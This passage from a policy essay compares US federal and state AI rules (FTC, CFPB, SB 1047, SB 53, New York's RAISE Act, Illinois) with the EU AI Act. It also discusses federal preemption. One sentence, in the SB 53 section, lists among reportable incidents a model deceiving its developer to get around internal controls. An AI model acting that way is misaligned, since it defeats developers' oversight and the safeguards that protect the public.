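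The new reasoning matters well beyond Rytr, because any general-purpose chatbot can write a fake review and also has many honest uses. Under this reasoning, a chatbot's developer would be fairly safe unless it knew, or should have known, what a particular customer was doing. Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The Rite Aid case would probably meet that standard, since the system had misidentified real customers. A case against a developer for releasing a risky model would be much harder to make.

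The FTC says it will continue to pursue companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive customers about what their AI can do. In the Rytr order, it cites as an example its case against DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service. But the FTC finalized the DoNotPay order on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office, so it is weak evidence of how many such cases the current leadership will bring.

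### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

The CFPB retreated further in May 2025, when it withdrew the 67 guidance documents listed in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). They include both circulars on explaining credit decisions and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion. Russell Vought, the acting director, wrote that the agency would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting enforcement back to what statutes require. This is close to the opposite of G'sell's advice, which was to provide continuous guidance and increase enforcement.

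The withdrawal didn't change the law, so a lender that can't explain why it refused someone credit is still breaking it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers, points out that the statutes, the regulations and the official interpretations of the regulations remain in place, and that a later director could easily restore the guidance (NCLC, 2025). The example of the applicant's car comes from one of those interpretations, not from the circular.

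The CFPB is now less likely to enforce lenders' duty to explain. G'sell hoped this duty would keep opaque models out of lending, but that depended on heavy penalties, which deter few lenders if they don't expect to pay them.

Others besides the CFPB can still enforce parts of consumer finance law. Borrowers can sue, and NCLC advises their lawyers to keep using the reasoning in the withdrawn circulars, since judges care more about whether an argument is sound than about who now endorses it. In his notice, Vought names the FTC, the Justice Department and the states as enforcers whose work overlaps with the CFPB's. But one of the 67 documents he withdrew was the CFPB's 2022 interpretation of states' authority to enforce the federal consumer finance statute, and the agency formally rescinded that interpretation three days later.

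## How do state laws and California's SB 1047 compare with the EU's AI Act?

Federal agencies can enforce only the laws Congress gives them, and when G'sell finished her draft in July 2024, members of Congress had proposed many new ones. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed the most ambitious plan. They wanted an independent body to license developers of models that were as capable as GPT-4 or intended for high-risk uses. They also wanted Congress to let people sue AI companies for harm and to make clear that Section 230 doesn't protect AI output. The plan attracted little support from other legislators.

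In April 2024, a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney proposed a narrower licensing plan. Developers of frontier models would have needed a license before deployment, but it would have covered only their safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Other bills relied on disclosure. One would have required companies to assess the software they use to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, and to send yearly summaries to the FTC. Another would have required disclosures about training data and computing power.

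G'sell thought none of these bills was close to passing. She expected Congress to agree on disclosure rules, or on narrow laws against specific harms, sooner than on a new agency. Congress did pass a narrow law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Congress still hasn't passed a general disclosure law for AI developers.

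### How the AI Act works

The EU passed a comprehensive law in 2024. Bowen and Lölfing (2026), in *Patchwork vs Framework*, trace its design to product safety, fundamental rights and the goal of a single market. Most of the AI Act sorts systems by their intended use, and G'sell describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** The Act bans these uses, which include some kinds of social scoring.
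- **High:** Companies can sell these systems if they manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Software that screens job applicants is one example.
- **Limited, or "transparency":** Companies must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, for instance, or label a deepfake.
- **Minimal:** The Act adds almost no duties for systems such as spam filters.

This scheme doesn't suit a model like GPT-4, which has no single intended use, so EU lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models themselves during the negotiations. Developers generally have to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and red-team them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. CSIS's *Toward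 a Federal Framework* points out that the EU can also designate models below that threshold.

Researchers at Stanford counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #60*. Most oblige developers to give information to governments or to companies that build on the model. Only the summary of training data could tell the public much, and G'sell seems to want more openness than that.

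The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due a year later, but the EU has moved to postpone them. In her interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell says this backtracking worries her because Europe adopts ambitious rules and then retreats for fear of Trump's reaction. She doesn't expect other countries to copy the AI Act as they copied the GDPR.

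### State laws on deepfakes and discrimination

American states mostly started with deepfakes. By July 2024, 29 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 18 had laws on deepfakes in elections. Many of these laws go further than the AI Act's labeling duty, because they punish whoever spreads the image or let the victim sue. But they are much narrower, and most don't affect how developers build models.

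Colorado's 2024 law was closer to the European approach. It borrowed the idea of "high-risk" systems and applied it to software that substantially affects decisions in areas such as jobs, credit, housing and health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People could ask for an explanation of a decision against them, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defense if it also followed NIST's voluntary framework or a similar one.

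G'sell thought other states might follow Colorado, but noted that a similar bill in Connecticut had failed when the governor threatened a veto. Colorado then scaled back its own law in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

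### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety supported it, while Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open to Future* (2024). Wiener amended the bill heavily that August, so G'sell's July draft doesn't describe the version the legislature passed. For example, the draft mentions a Frontier Model Division that would review developers' safety protocols, but according to Bustamante's summary of the bill's progress, the amendments removed it. The final version would have set up a Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

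SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms." Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* lists mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, harm on that scale from acts that would be crimes if humans committed them, and comparably serious threats to public safety. Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also counted. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favors free trade, objects that the bill addressed only "humanity-ending disasters." That is an exaggeration, since a cyberattack on a power grid could cause $500 million in damage without killing anyone.

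| | AI Act | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and users of AI systems, depending on the use, and developers of general-purpose models | Developers of the largest models, with some duties for compute providers and auditors |
| Harms | Threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, plus systemic risks | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm |
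| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk, none for high-risk uses | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| Before release | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety protocol before training, then assess the risks and add safeguards |
| Shutdown | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it | Developers must be able to shut down models they control |
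| Audits | No yearly outside audit of general-purpose models | Yearly outside audit |
| Liability | Fines, with compensation left to other laws | Attorney general could sue over harm or imminent threats |
| Enforcement | European Commission for general-purpose models, mainly national authorities for other systems | State attorney general |

The AI Act covers many more everyday harms. A biased hiring tool can be high-risk in Europe even if its model is small, while SB 1047 would not have covered it. Lumenova AI (2024) gives the Act's maximum fine as 7 percent of a company's annual revenue or 35 million euros. That maximum is for banned uses, and developers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3 percent or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

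SB 1047 was stricter about what a developer must do if the tests go badly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This was still much weaker than the licenses that senators had proposed in Congress, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment afterwards.

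G'sell's draft reports a complaint that SB 1047 would make open-source developers responsible for what other people do with their models. In its 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controls, so the models people download would not contain a kill switch. This answers only part of the complaint, because a developer would still have had to judge a model's danger before releasing weights that it could never recall.

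### Two models under three rules

Suppose a company trains Model A, with 500 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, which is 3 × 10²⁵ for Model A. Model B has 1 trillion parameters and trains on about 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Both models exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that both pose systemic risk. Under Executive Order 14110, while it was in force, only Model B's developer would have had to report to the Commerce Department.

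SB 1047 would not have covered Model A, whose training takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Model B exceeds that threshold, but the bill also required a training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training Model B takes 5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 139 million chip-hours, and costs about $278 million, so SB 1047 would have covered it. If computing later became two-thirds cheaper, training an identical model would cost about $93 million, and the bill would not cover it even though it would be just as dangerous.

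The cost condition would therefore have loosened the law over time. The Assembly committee presented it as a reassurance because only the legislature could have changed it and small companies could be confident of staying outside the law. But a company could have come under the bill if it spent at least $10 million adapting someone else's covered model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*.

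### Regulating the model or its uses

G'sell argues for regulating the technology as well as its uses because general-purpose models have an "uncertain reach." A company that uses AI to screen job applicants can assess the risks of that use and take responsibility for them. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon won't comply with such a requirement, so a law that covers only uses can't stop them in time. The developer can test whether a model is able to give that help before releasing it, and try to remove or block the ability.

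Her draft is less consistent on SB 1047. She writes that critics could see the bill as a "Procrustean attempt" to regulate a whole technology, sacrificing good uses because of harm a model might someday do. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had made a similar argument. This passage mostly reports what others thought of a pending bill. Her conclusions are a better guide to her own view, because they are recommendations and she repeated them in the revised edition.

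In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that size and cost are poor measures of a model's danger. He thought a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

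Acting on the second objection would move California toward the AI Act's rules about uses, and the objection shares the weakness G'sell sees in such rules. Later evidence supports the first objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Neither SB 1047 nor Biden's order would have covered those models under its general compute threshold. The AI Act's lower threshold may cover many of them, but Anthropic didn't give exact figures.

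This is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but it doesn't justify leaving models unregulated. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly solves the problem. A law could also use compute to decide which models to test and then base the stricter duties on the results. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and G'sell makes a similar argument about waiting.

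G'sell returned to the bill after the veto in *California's SB1047 vs EU AI Act* (G'sell, Gillman and Ayer, 2024), which compares it with the EU law. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's article on her report credits her with saying that "proactive guardrails should be implemented." Those words are from Newsom's veto message, so they are poor evidence of what G'sell thought of SB 1047.

### What states passed after the veto

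After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025). SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, and Newsom had objected to its thresholds of size and cost a year earlier.

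SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around internal controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours, according to a memo by Freshfields, which calls the AI Act "highly prescriptive" by comparison. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

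New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois then brought back the audit requirement. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the only US law requiring independent audits of AI labs' safety practices, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The audits will be annual, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

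Dunne thinks the three states coordinated their laws. If so, a developer may be able to comply with all three using largely the same documents, which weakens the complaint that every state is going its own way. But a compute threshold is still a problem. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, they don't meet SB 53's definition of a frontier model, even when they are among the most capable in the world.

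### One rule or fifty

When G'sell presented her report in October 2024, the panel included Wiener and Gerard de Graaf, the EU's senior digital envoy to the United States. According to The Stanford Daily, de Graaf argued that rules that vary by state make regulation complex and may stifle innovation, while a company in Europe can serve all 27 member states under one rule. Wiener replied that Congress had done almost nothing significant on technology in over 25 years, apart from forcing ByteDance to divest from TikTok.

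G'sell told Renaissance Numérique that de Graaf's argument is now her "go-to argument" in Silicon Valley, where executives complain about hundreds of state laws. That number is somewhat misleading, because state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 but only 136 became law, and only a handful of those put broad duties on companies that build or use AI, according to MultiState's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Elections and 2026 State Partisan Control* (2025). Europe also avoided 27 different laws by passing one demanding law, whereas Trump and his allies in Congress first tried to remove state rules without putting much in their place.

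Their first attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress later rejected a similar ban in a defense bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026). In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order in which he complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and accused laws like Colorado's of forcing models to give false results, according to Goodwin's *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025). He also told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

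G'sell thinks the order raises serious constitutional problems, because a president can't in principle stop states from legislating. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the order didn't directly cancel any state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a court, for example by arguing that the law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. That argument is hard to win after the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork in 2023, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled.

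The FTC tried another approach in July 2026, when its two commissioners voted to seek comments on a policy statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

G'sell explains in her draft that Congress can either replace state laws or set a floor that leaves states free to be stricter. Industry generally prefers replacement and civil society groups generally prefer a floor, and she warns that this disagreement can stop a bill from passing. It already helped defeat a federal privacy bill, because members of Congress from states such as California didn't want to lose their states' stronger protections.

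A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors or rules for companies that use AI.

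Broadband Breakfast reports that in November 2026 Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, which would leave more protective state laws in force. That version will have a better chance in the House once Democrats take control in January 2027. Under it, Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, but somebody would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" when it is stricter in one respect and weaker in another.
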